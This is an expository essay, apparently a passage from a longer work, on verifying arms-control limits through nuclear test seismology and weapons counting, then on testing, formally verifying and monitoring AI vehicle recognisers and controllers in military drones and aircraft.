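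The preparations needed more access than either country had ever given the other. By June 1988, the United States had 34 technicians at the Soviet site, and Soviet scientists had already been in Nevada during three American tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show Air Force crews tying down 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Kazakhstan.

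The American test, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviet test followed at Shagan River on 14 September. Both governments kept the official results secret, so the on-site figures come from press reports:

| Explosion | Method | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 17 August 1988 | CORRTEX | 155 to 163 |
| Nevada, 17 August 1988 | Soviet seismic stations | 140 |
| Shagan River, 14 September 1988 | American on-site hydrodynamic measurement | 115 |
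| Shagan River, 14 September 1988 | Soviet on-site hydrodynamic measurement | 122 |
| Shagan River, 14 September 1988 | Distant seismic stations | 113 |

Washington's preferred method put the yield of an American test in Nevada above the treaty limit, while the method it distrusted gave a figure below the limit. When the Soviet news agency TASS drew attention to this, the State Department replied that the test had conformed to the limit. That was possible, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 155 kilotons is compatible with a true yield of about 119 to 202 kilotons. The Soviet Union could have made the same defence of the tests that the American administration had called likely violations.

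Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström estimated the Soviet explosion's yield at 113 kilotons from seismic data in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 1989. Their uncertainty factor of 1.62 at 95 per cent confidence gives a range of about 70 to 183 kilotons. The central value is within 8 per cent of both on-site measurements. This strongly supports the site correction, since the old correction would have given more than twice that yield. But the range extends well past the 150-kiloton limit, so this estimate alone could not have shown that the test was legal. One close match also cannot establish how large the errors usually are.

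Sykes later calibrated the Shagan River test site without taking Soviet figures on trust. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many of their older tests. Sykes left the Shagan River yields out and fitted a line to explosions elsewhere, correcting for the difference in rock. The published yields fell very close to that line. For two tests in 1972, for example, the Soviet figures were 165 and 140 kilotons, and his combined estimates from two kinds of wave were 154 and 138.

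The Soviet Union's willingness to hold the experiment was also evidence that it had not been cheating. A calibration improves estimates of past tests as well as future ones, so it would have helped expose any earlier violations. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the experiment's main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists.

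The treaty's final protocol, agreed in 1990, allowed both hydrodynamic and seismic measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons. It came into force on 11 December that year, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

### Counting missiles and warheads

Most nuclear agreements have limited the number of weapons rather than their yields, so verifying them means counting. Governments start with what treaties call national technical means, which are the satellites, radars and other instruments that a country operates without entering the other's territory. Since 1972, US-Soviet and US-Russian arms treaties have commonly forbidden each side to interfere with these instruments or deliberately hide weapons from them. Governments can count missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but negotiators needed inspectors to check inside sealed canisters and under missiles' nose cones.

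The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20, but permitted the longer-range SS-25. Both missiles travelled in canisters on large mobile launchers, and their first stages looked alike. An inspector at a former SS-20 base might therefore have to check that a canister said to hold an SS-25 did not hold an SS-20, without the right to open it.

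Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons. Plutonium in a warhead gives off a steady trickle of neutrons, which pass through the canister wall. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the strength and pattern of the radiation differed. The two sides first took readings from known missiles of both types as a reference for later inspections. The readings distinguished the missiles but revealed little about how the warheads worked, which made it easier to negotiate inspections without exposing secrets. At the Votkinsk factory, where Soviet workers assembled the SS-25, American inspectors kept a permanent watch on the gates and could X-ray part of a departing canister.

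New START, which the United States and Russia brought into force in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. It counted the warheads actually on each missile, whereas an earlier treaty, START I, had assigned a fixed number to each type of missile, so every Trident II counted as eight warheads even if it carried four. Because bombers do not normally stand loaded, New START counted each one as a single warhead, although a B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Warheads in storage and short-range nuclear weapons did not count at all, so Russia could have a stockpile nearly three times as large as its 1,550 limit.

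Each side gave the other a full set of figures twice a year, reported movements in between, and put a unique identifier on every missile. Each side could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile, the hosts exposed its front end with the warheads under covers, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. If the hosts said that an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. If one missile in ten had carried more warheads than declared, the cheating government would have risked detection each time inspectors chose a missile, and ten random inspections would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

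Much of this had stopped before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped supplying data, and the United States then withheld its own. When the treaty expired, so did its binding limits, the legal right to inspections and data, and the ban on interfering with each other's satellites. Each side can still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but must again estimate how many warheads each missile carries. That is also the number either side could raise fastest, by loading warheads it already has in storage.

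### Why these methods worked

A warhead's yield is an amount of energy, so when the warhead is tested, another state can estimate the yield from seismometer readings in Norway, whatever the owner declares. The detection rate of a drone's vehicle recogniser produces no signal that can be measured from abroad. A rival can film the drone's attacks and count the hits, but it can't calculate the detection rate without also counting the trucks the drone flew past.

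Of the problems in estimating the yield of nuclear tests from seismic signals, calibration took the longest to settle. It succeeded because the rock under the test site in Kazakhstan does not change from one test to the next, so a single explosion of known yield helped to interpret hundreds of others, including some from twenty years before. Two governments could in principle calibrate an image-recognition system by running an agreed set of images through it, but its owner could invalidate the calibration by retraining the system the following week.

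Counting weapons depended on their being large, costly and hard to move unseen. A missile needs a silo, a submarine or a heavy vehicle, and a satellite can find all three. A learned system's weights fit on a memory card, so proposals for checking limits on AI tend to focus on something bulkier, such as the data centres where developers train large models.

The treaty's limit also kept its meaning, since 150 kilotons was the same amount of energy in 1990 as in 1974. The limit did become less important militarily, because, as Van der Vink and Paine point out, more accurate missiles made high yields less valuable. In the formula for probability of damage, halving a missile's circular error probable (CEP) has the same effect as multiplying its yield by eight. Both sides could still measure the yield they had agreed to limit. With a general-purpose model, even the measured value is unsettled,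 since it depends on how testers elicit the model's capabilities.

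## Testing a system trained for one task

The owner of a vehicle-recognising drone can run the recogniser thousands of times and compare its answers with the truth, which no foreign inspector can do. Armed forces have been slow to do this systematically. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) described the US Air Force's testing of AI as largely ad hoc. The Department of Defense has since issued two advisory guidebooks. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) covers AI components such as the recogniser, and *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers whole machines that act without continuous human control.

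### A claim that a test can refute

A testable claim includes the operating conditions and the permitted error rates. For the drone, the claim might be that in daylight, from 100 to 300 metres above open farmland, with or without snow, the recogniser reports at least 90 per cent of uncamouflaged military trucks and wrongly reports no more than 5 per cent of civilian vehicles. Testers then know which flights to arrange, and a commander knows that the claim does not cover towns or night.

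Officials often fail to write such claims. The Department of Defense's September guidebook lists requirements that are too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable among the main difficulties. The National Academies committee warned that a narrow specification could lead buyers to reject a system that had tested better than they expected. It considered deciding what to test against a lasting problem, because officials need one requirement for the network alone and another for the network inside a weapon. For example, a recogniser that finds 95 per cent of trucks in sharp still pictures may find far fewer through a vibrating camera.

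### Missed targets and false targets

The recogniser can miss a military truck, or it can report one that is not there. Testers measure the first error with recall, the share of military trucks it finds, and the second with precision, the share of its reports that are right. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be high despite both kinds of error. The Department of Defense's February guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which would be useless despite being 99.99999 per cent accurate.

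Precision also depends on the share of vehicles that are military. Suppose the recogniser exactly meets the claim above, with a recall of 90 per cent and false reports on 5 per cent of civilian vehicles. On a road near the front, it passes over 1,000 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles and makes 900 correct reports and 50 false ones, a precision of 95 per cent. It then passes over 100 military trucks and 1,900 civilian vehicles in farmland further back, and makes 90 correct reports and 95 false ones. Precision falls to 49 per cent, although the network is the same. A test set in which half of the vehicles are military would give only the first figure.

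Developers can lower the score at which the drone reports a truck, so that it misses fewer trucks but makes more false reports, or raise it for the opposite effect. The right balance depends on how the drone is used. If an operator checks every report, a false one wastes a few seconds, while a missed truck may do much more harm. If the drone attacks by itself after losing its radio link, a false report may kill a farmer. The February guidebook therefore recommends that testers check whether the developers trained the network with the users' priorities, and it expresses doubt about popular scores such as F1, which gives recall and precision equal weight.

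### Drawing the test cases

Developers commonly hold back 10 to 30 per cent of their labelled data for testing, and the February guidebook recommends that outside testers keep a separate part of their own. Picking the held-back images at random is not enough. Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, so a random split puts almost the same picture in both the training and test data. It is safer to hold back all the images from particular flights, places and vehicles.

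Testers must also choose the conditions. The September guidebook lists weather, terrain, background traffic and enemy action among those that vary, and estimates that they can combine in billions to trillions of ways. Even six conditions with four settings each give 4,096 combinations, and testing each one 299 times would take about 1.2 million trials. Testers therefore use statistical designs that vary several conditions at once in a planned pattern, so that every flight provides information about all of them. These designs save the most trials when conditions act separately or combine in simple ways. The National Academies committee described the failures of many AI models as brittle and hard to anticipate, so a design that tests only a few of the combinations could easily miss a failure that occurs only with snow, low sun and white paint together.

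### How many trials

Let *R* be the reliability that testers want to show, here the share of military trucks found. If the true figure is *R*, the chance of finding *n* trucks in a row is *R*^*n*. Testers choose *n* so that this chance is no more than 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence they want. This gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Reliability to be shown | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
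|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

A confidence of 95 per cent means that a recogniser below the required standard would pass such a test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true. A single miss fails the test unless the testers allowed for one in advance, which raises the requirement in the second row from 299 trials to 473.

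The third row matters for large fleets, where even a small error rate can produce many mistakes. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a competition it held in 2026, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). If each carried a recogniser and used it for one attack, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 600 mistaken attacks, and a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 60.

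### Why image counts mislead

The formula assumes independent trials. Suppose a team takes 3,000 images on 30 flights, 100 on each, and the recogniser gets every one right. This would support a reliability of 99.9 per cent if the images were independent, but images from one flight share the same light, the same camera and often the same trucks, so mistakes tend to come in groups.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *ρ*. At 0, a mistake on one image says nothing about the others from that flight, and at 1 they all succeed or fail together. If each flight gives *m* images, then *n* images are worth roughly

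*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, and the 3,000 images are worth about 144. A perfect score on 144 trials supports a reliability of about 97.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The test therefore leaves room for about 20 times as many misses as the image count suggests.

Taking more pictures on the same flights hardly helps. At 1,000 images per flight, the team would have 30,000 images, equivalent to about 149 independent ones, and taking even more on those flights could not raise that number above 150. To support a claim of 99.9 per cent at 100 images per flight, the team would need about 623 flights.

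A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, on 289 images of military vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. It scored 81, 45 and 88 per cent on the three videos. If each video supplied a third of the images, those scores imply a correlation of about 0.23, and the 289 images provide only as much information as about a dozen independent ones. Three videos are too few for a firm estimate. If a recogniser makes no mistakes in a test, testers cannot see how its mistakes cluster, so they have to take the correlation from an earlier test that it partly failed.

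### When conditions change

These calculations apply only while the drone meets the conditions that the testers sampled. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of distribution shift. If *x* is the image and *y* the correct label, a covariate shift changes *p*(*x*), the distribution of images, as when snow falls. A label shift changes *p*(*y*), the mix of vehicles, while each type looks the same. The move from the front-line road to the farmland was a label shift. In a concept shift, the correct label for the same image changes, for example because the enemy has started to carry ammunition in civilian lorries.

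Shaya measured the effect of a covariate shift using radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models. The network was trained on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. It named the right model in 96.8 per cent of held-back images from those two scenes, but in only 22.8 per cent of images from a factory, a town and woodland. Random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

Accuracy fell on new scenes partly because the network had learned the ground as well as the vehicles. Shaya's clearest evidence comes from MSTAR, an older set of radar images of ten military vehicles on which networks score about 99 per cent. When Shaya blanked out everything except a thin frame of ground at the edge of each image, a network trained on those frames still named the vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time. In the scene-change test, blanking out most of the background in both training and testing raised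 accuracy on new scenes from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent. That recovers only 8 of the 74 points lost, so the background cannot be the whole cause.

The viewing angle also affected accuracy. With the number of training images held constant, accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Adding images from the missing angle for only some vehicles reduced accuracy on the rest. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those vehicles fell from 22.4 to 9.0 per cent, because the network mostly misidentified them as vehicles it had been trained on from that angle. An army with many overhead images of old enemy trucks but none of the newest one could have the same problem.

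Telling 40 vehicle models apart is harder than telling trucks from cars, and radar images differ from a drone camera's, so these percentages do not apply to the recogniser. The scores from Ukraine come from conditions closer to its own. Alblas and colleagues attributed the differences between their three videos to image quality. But they used a general image-and-text model without further training on military vehicles, and a network trained for the task might have performed better on the worst video.

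They also tried to automate finding patterns in a classifier's mistakes. One model grouped test images by their surroundings, and another described in words what each group had in common. The method found artificial disturbances the team had added to pictures of dogs. For images of military vehicles, the groups' descriptions overlapped, and the team concluded that the method could not yet replace human inspection.

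An average score can also hide the point at which a recogniser stops working. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) argues that users need to know whether accuracy declines gradually as smoke or foliage covers more of a vehicle, or collapses at a certain level. If accuracy collapses when leaves cover 40 per cent of a truck, an average over light and heavy cover will understate accuracy below that level and overstate it above.

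### Deliberate deception

The zero-failure formula assumes that test conditions are drawn at random, but an enemy looks for conditions that defeat the recogniser. Paul Scharre describes an early example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a system to detect people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. If the eight attempts were independent, the formula gives a success rate for such tricks of at least 69 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The attempts were not fully independent, because some Marines shared a trick, but the system had plainly learned to recognise little besides people walking.

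Designers now use computers to search for such tricks. *VFACamou* (2026) describes a method for generating clothing patterns that are meant to lower a detector's scores from a drone's viewing angles and blend into the surroundings well enough to fool people too. The patterns significantly reduced detection rates in tests on eight detectors. They are a harder test than the Marines' improvisation, because a human operator would notice a moving cardboard box.

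Attackers also face difficulties. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that the imperceptible changes that can make a classifier mislabel an image work less well against detectors, which must also find the object in the scene. Patterns designed in a simulator may also lose their effect on a real vehicle, so testers should paint real trucks and fly over them. Even then, the failure of some attacks does not show that others would fail. The September guidebook recommends repeated attacks of varied kinds and acknowledges that testers' assumptions about an enemy may be wrong.

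### Misplaced confidence

A recogniser normally turns its scores into numbers that add up to 1 and look like probabilities, such as 0.9 for "truck". Training fits these numbers to the training images, but nothing makes them fall when an image is unfamiliar.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a test of an experimental US Air Force program for finding missiles, Defense One reported. The program's training data showed a single missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program's own figures implied that it was right 90 per cent of the time, but the true rate was about 25 per cent. Shaya's later result of 26 per cent for a 45-degree change of angle suggests that a fall of this size is not unusual.

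The problem is worse in the field, where nobody labels the images and commanders may have only the system's own confidence scores to go by. A simple way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average those scores, so an average of 0.9 gives an estimate of 90 per cent. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that such methods tend to overestimate the performance of radar detectors under distribution shift. The error grows as the mix of labels the detector assigns moves further from its earlier mix.

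The paper's alternative compares the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in the training data, and calculates how much probability would have to move to turn one into the other. The more that would have to move, the lower the estimated accuracy. The paper's theoretical analysis supports this method even when the detector's labels have shifted a great deal. For the drone, however, the true mix of vehicles also changes from place to place, so using the training mix as the reference could make the estimate too low over quiet farmland even when the detector is working well.

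### Testing again after each update

Most military models do not learn in the field, according to the National Academies committee, but when a model is retrained, testers have to repeat earlier tests on the new version to check that nothing has become worse. John Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects wartime updates within hours or days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports his suggestion that combat units might have their own qualified AI testers, because a central test centre would be too slow.

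Repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate system will pass by luck. Suppose developers submit 20 versions that all fall just short of 99 per cent reliability, and testers give each one 299 new trials. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. If the army fields the first version to pass, the test no longer provides the stated 95 per cent confidence. Testers can set a stricter standard for each attempt, or require the version that passes to pass again on new data.

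Reusing the same test images is also a problem, because developers gradually adjust the network to suit those images. The guidebooks recommend refreshing the test data and monitoring performance after fielding, because battlefield conditions change.

### What the guidebooks prescribe and concede

The September guidebook recommends starting with a single component, such as the camera and its recogniser, and running large batches of cheap simulated tests. Testers then drop the cases in which the component always fails or easily succeeds, and use expensive, realistic trials for the rest. If the trial results differ from the simulation, they correct the simulation and run the batch again. They then add components until they are testing the whole drone in an exercise. Testing continues after fielding, with monitoring and teams that try to make the system fail.

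The guidebook also recommends structured searches for hazards. In one method, system-theoretic process analysis, engineers map the commands and feedback that pass between people, software and machine, then ask what would happen if a command were missing, wrong, early or late. A team applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews and before the test flights, and found 50 more safety-critical issues. These led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. This is good evidence that the method finds hazards the standard reviews miss, though it cannot show how many remain.

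The Department of Defense concedes in the February guidebook that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that their errors do not follow a bell curve. Extreme errors are not unusual, especially on inputs far from the training data. The September guidebook warns that opaque components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It does not claim that its methods are sufficient, and it predicts that many serious failures will be too rare to show up before fielding. Both guidebooks recommend supplementing tests with mathematical proof for properties that engineers can state exactly.

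Simulation alone cannot fill the gap. The September guidebook describes simulations that could run through trillions of scenarios, but notes that they rely on simplifying assumptions to run that fast. DARPA's dogfighting software beat a human pilot in a simulator. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that when engineers installed it in a real aircraft with a safety pilot aboard, the pilots switched it off because of the same novel manoeuvres that had seemed impressive in simulation.

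### Field trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent field trials have exposed many failures, but few of them concern what a network has learned. The largest trial was the US Army's exercise at Fort Irwin in July 2026, where nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tried out more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. According to a critical account in The Wall Street Journal, summarised by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, servers overheated and batteries ran down in temperatures of about 43°C. Wind carried drones behind rocky ridges, where operators lost contact with them. Soldiers used no more than half of the drones' maximum flight time, to save power and avoid losing them. The drones were not fully autonomous, and AI did not help their operators, so the exercise provided little evidence about how well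 learned recognition works. AI tools did speed up intelligence analysis and target selection, but this does not show how often the selections were right.

Several other failures involved Anduril, an American arms company. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that two of the company's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in November 2025, one after nosediving 8,000 feet. The other went into a spiral, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. In January 2025, a Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, fell out of control in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction that it said it had fixed, but an army officer said the aircraft still needed better power management in extreme cold (DroneXL, 2025).

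The closest case to a failure of machine decision-making came in May 2025. More than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. This suggests a software fault, but ordinary code can fail this way as easily as a trained network.

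| Trial | Failure | Evidence about learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost X, Germany, January 2025 | Rotor malfunction | None |
| Drone boats, May 2025 | Boats did not follow instructions | Unclear, since ordinary code could be the cause |
| Altius, US Air Force tests, November 2025 | Loss of control in flight | None about target recognition |
| Fort Irwin, July 2026 | Heat, batteries, wind and radio links | Very little |

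Overall success rates combine the effects of these causes. Suppose that a drone completes its flight 80 per cent of the time, keeps the link it needs 85 per cent of the time and recognises the target 95 per cent of the time. If the three are independent, it succeeds in about 65 per cent of missions. A second drone with rates of 98, 98 and 68 per cent would also succeed about 65 per cent of the time. The first drone needs better batteries and radios, while the second needs its recognition network retrained. To tell the two cases apart, testers have to record the camera images and the network's scores on every flight. The February guidebook notes that programmes may have to add such recording equipment even though no single mission needs it.

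Hardware failures also limit what testers can learn about the recogniser. If heat and wind keep the drones on the ground, nobody collects images blurred by heat haze or a shaking camera. If better batteries then allowed the drones to fly in that weather, the recogniser would be used in conditions where nobody had tested it.

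## Proving limits on a network's behaviour and enforcing them in use

Testers can run a million images through a drone's vehicle recogniser and still miss the kind on which it fails. A formal proof covers every input in a defined region, but only for properties that engineers can state exactly, which excludes much of what a commander wants to know. Engineers therefore also use run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor overrides a controller that is about to cross a limit.

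### What a proof establishes

Let *f* be the network, *X* a region of inputs and *Y* a set of acceptable outputs. The property to be proved is that *f*(*x*) lies in *Y* for every *x* in *X*. Verification software searches for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. Finding one disproves the property, and showing that none can exist proves it. Often the software runs out of time before it does either.

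Suppose a tiny network helps to keep a drone on course. Its input *x* is the drone's distance from the planned track, from −1 (100 metres left) to 1 (100 metres right). Its output *y* is the strength of the turn back. The network has two units, *a* and *b*:

*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *a* + *b*

Engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5, the sharpest turn the airframe can withstand. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value of each unit separately. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds *y* between 0 and 2. This is too loose to prove the property, even though it is true. *y* cannot reach 2 because *a* is largest at *x* = 1 and *b* at *x* = −1, and the drone cannot be on both sides of the track at once. In a deep network, the looseness of each layer's bounds carries into the next, so the final bound can be far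 above any output the network can produce.

One remedy is to split the region at *x* = 0. When *x* is between −1 and 0, *a* is 0 and *b* is at most 1. When *x* is between 0 and 1, *b* is 0 and *a* is at most 1. So *y* never exceeds 1 in either half, which proves the property. But each extra unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could require 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits.

Another remedy is to bound each unit by a sloping line instead of a fixed number. Between −1 and 1, *a* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1 without splitting. The best current tools combine such lines with splitting.

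### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It originally stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and this size was a concern for certified aircraft computers. Developers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading and the two speeds). It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

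Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but any finite number leaves cases between them untested. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties for every input in the relevant regions. They proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Another property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved this for 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.

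One search found an input on which a network contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property was false for 35 networks, but the team then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so the mistake was in the requirement.

Proving what a network will advise does not prove that aircraft will miss each other, because aircraft take time to turn and the other one may turn as well. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) combined bounds on the networks' outputs with assumed limits on how the aircraft move, then calculated every way an encounter could develop. This proved some experimental networks safe, but unsafe encounters became possible when Julian relaxed those limits.

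### What the tools could prove in 2026

Developers of verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 3,373 queries in the main track, on networks with from about 100 weights to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

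Progress on ACAS Xu has been very fast. Three tools settled all 186 queries within the 116-second limit per query. One of them, PyRAT, proved the property that had taken 110 hours in 2017. It did so for all 45 networks, in less than three seconds each. An AI coding agent wrote the competition's runner-up, Vibecheck, under the direction of its two developers over two months.

The winner's results on five of the tasks show how uneven the picture is:

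| Network | Weights | Queries | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor flight controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some queries on the large VGG-16 network allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are small, but they contain more complicated operations, and the people who set the task had removed the easy queries. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, each with a limit of 100 seconds. This result calls for caution because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks, and the setters had also removed nearly all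 the transformer queries with known counterexamples, so the task was unlikely to expose a false proof.

Traffic-sign recognition is the closest of these tasks to what the drone's recogniser does, and the results are discouraging. The tools had to determine whether a network would keep its answer when every pixel could change slightly. The winner found a counterexample in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved that the answer would stay the same in any of them.

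Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it loses some accuracy. One network in the competition, trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2 parts in 255, classified 84 per cent of its test images correctly, and a tool could prove that the answer was stable for 66 per cent. When developers trained the same design to withstand changes of 8 parts in 255, those figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent.

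The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from one tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. They want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Many tools are also designed for exact arithmetic, but the drone's computer rounds numbers, so an output very close to a limit can fall on the wrong side of it.

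### Why nobody can prove that a network recognises tanks

Katz and colleagues could define "directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles because their network's inputs were physical quantities. A recogniser's inputs are pixel brightness values, and nobody has a formula that picks out every image containing a tank. Such a formula would itself be a perfect recogniser, so the network would be unnecessary.

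Researchers usually prove something narrower, called local robustness. They take one labelled picture and show that the network gives the same label to every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount, *δ*. This rules out every attack within that limit, which is much stronger evidence than the failure of the attacks that testers tried.

The region covered by the proof contains a huge number of images, but they all look the same to a person. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, letting each pixel stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker gives up to 3^10,000 images, a number with 4,772 digits. If the tank moves one pixel to the left, the pixels along its edges change by far more than one shade and the proof no longer applies. One competition task does cover camera movement, but only over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is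 less than a drone's camera shakes.

The proof also depends on the label a person gave the picture. If the label is wrong, a successful proof shows that the drone will reliably make the same mistake.

Some researchers use a second network, which generates images, to define the region of inputs to check. In one competition task, the generator distorts a handwritten digit in ways learned from examples, and the tools check every distortion within a certain range. Several tools settled all 72 queries, proving 64 of them. These distortions are more realistic than small shifts in brightness, but the check covers only those the generator can produce. A generator trained on fresh snow, for example, may never produce the grey slush that causes the recogniser to fail.

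### A monitor that can take over

Engineers who cannot prove that a controller is safe can still limit what it does. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes run-time assurance as a monitor that watches the output of a complex controller, which can be a neural network or a human pilot, and intervenes when necessary. According to the paper, this is the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. Fighter aircraft already carry a related system, Auto GCAS, which has no neural network and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

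The backup can be less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that it only needs to be simple, verified and able to keep or restore safety. For example, a backup that can only turn a drone round and fly it level is enough to keep the drone out of forbidden airspace.

The US Air Force Test Pilot School helped to test a monitor of this kind on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it works. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The monitor repeatedly simulates what would happen if the turn began now, and finds the smallest margin, *h*, between the simulated path and any limit. It then blends the pilot's command, *u*₁, with the backup's command, *u*₂:

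*u* = (1 − *λ*)*u*₁ + *λu*₂, where *λ* = e^(−*βh*)

Far from a limit, *λ* is almost 0 and the pilot flies the aircraft. At the limit, *h* is 0, so *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant *β* sets how late the monitor intervenes.

The simulation matters because a fast aircraft needs room to turn, so a monitor that intervened only at the boundary would act far too late to keep the aircraft inside it. The radius of a level turn is *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *V* is the speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres.

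The tests covered 14 scenarios over five flights, and the pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and did not cross the virtual fence. But it exceeded the upper limit of 4 g by a fraction of a g, because the monitor used a simplified model of how the aircraft's controls respond. It also bobbed near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.

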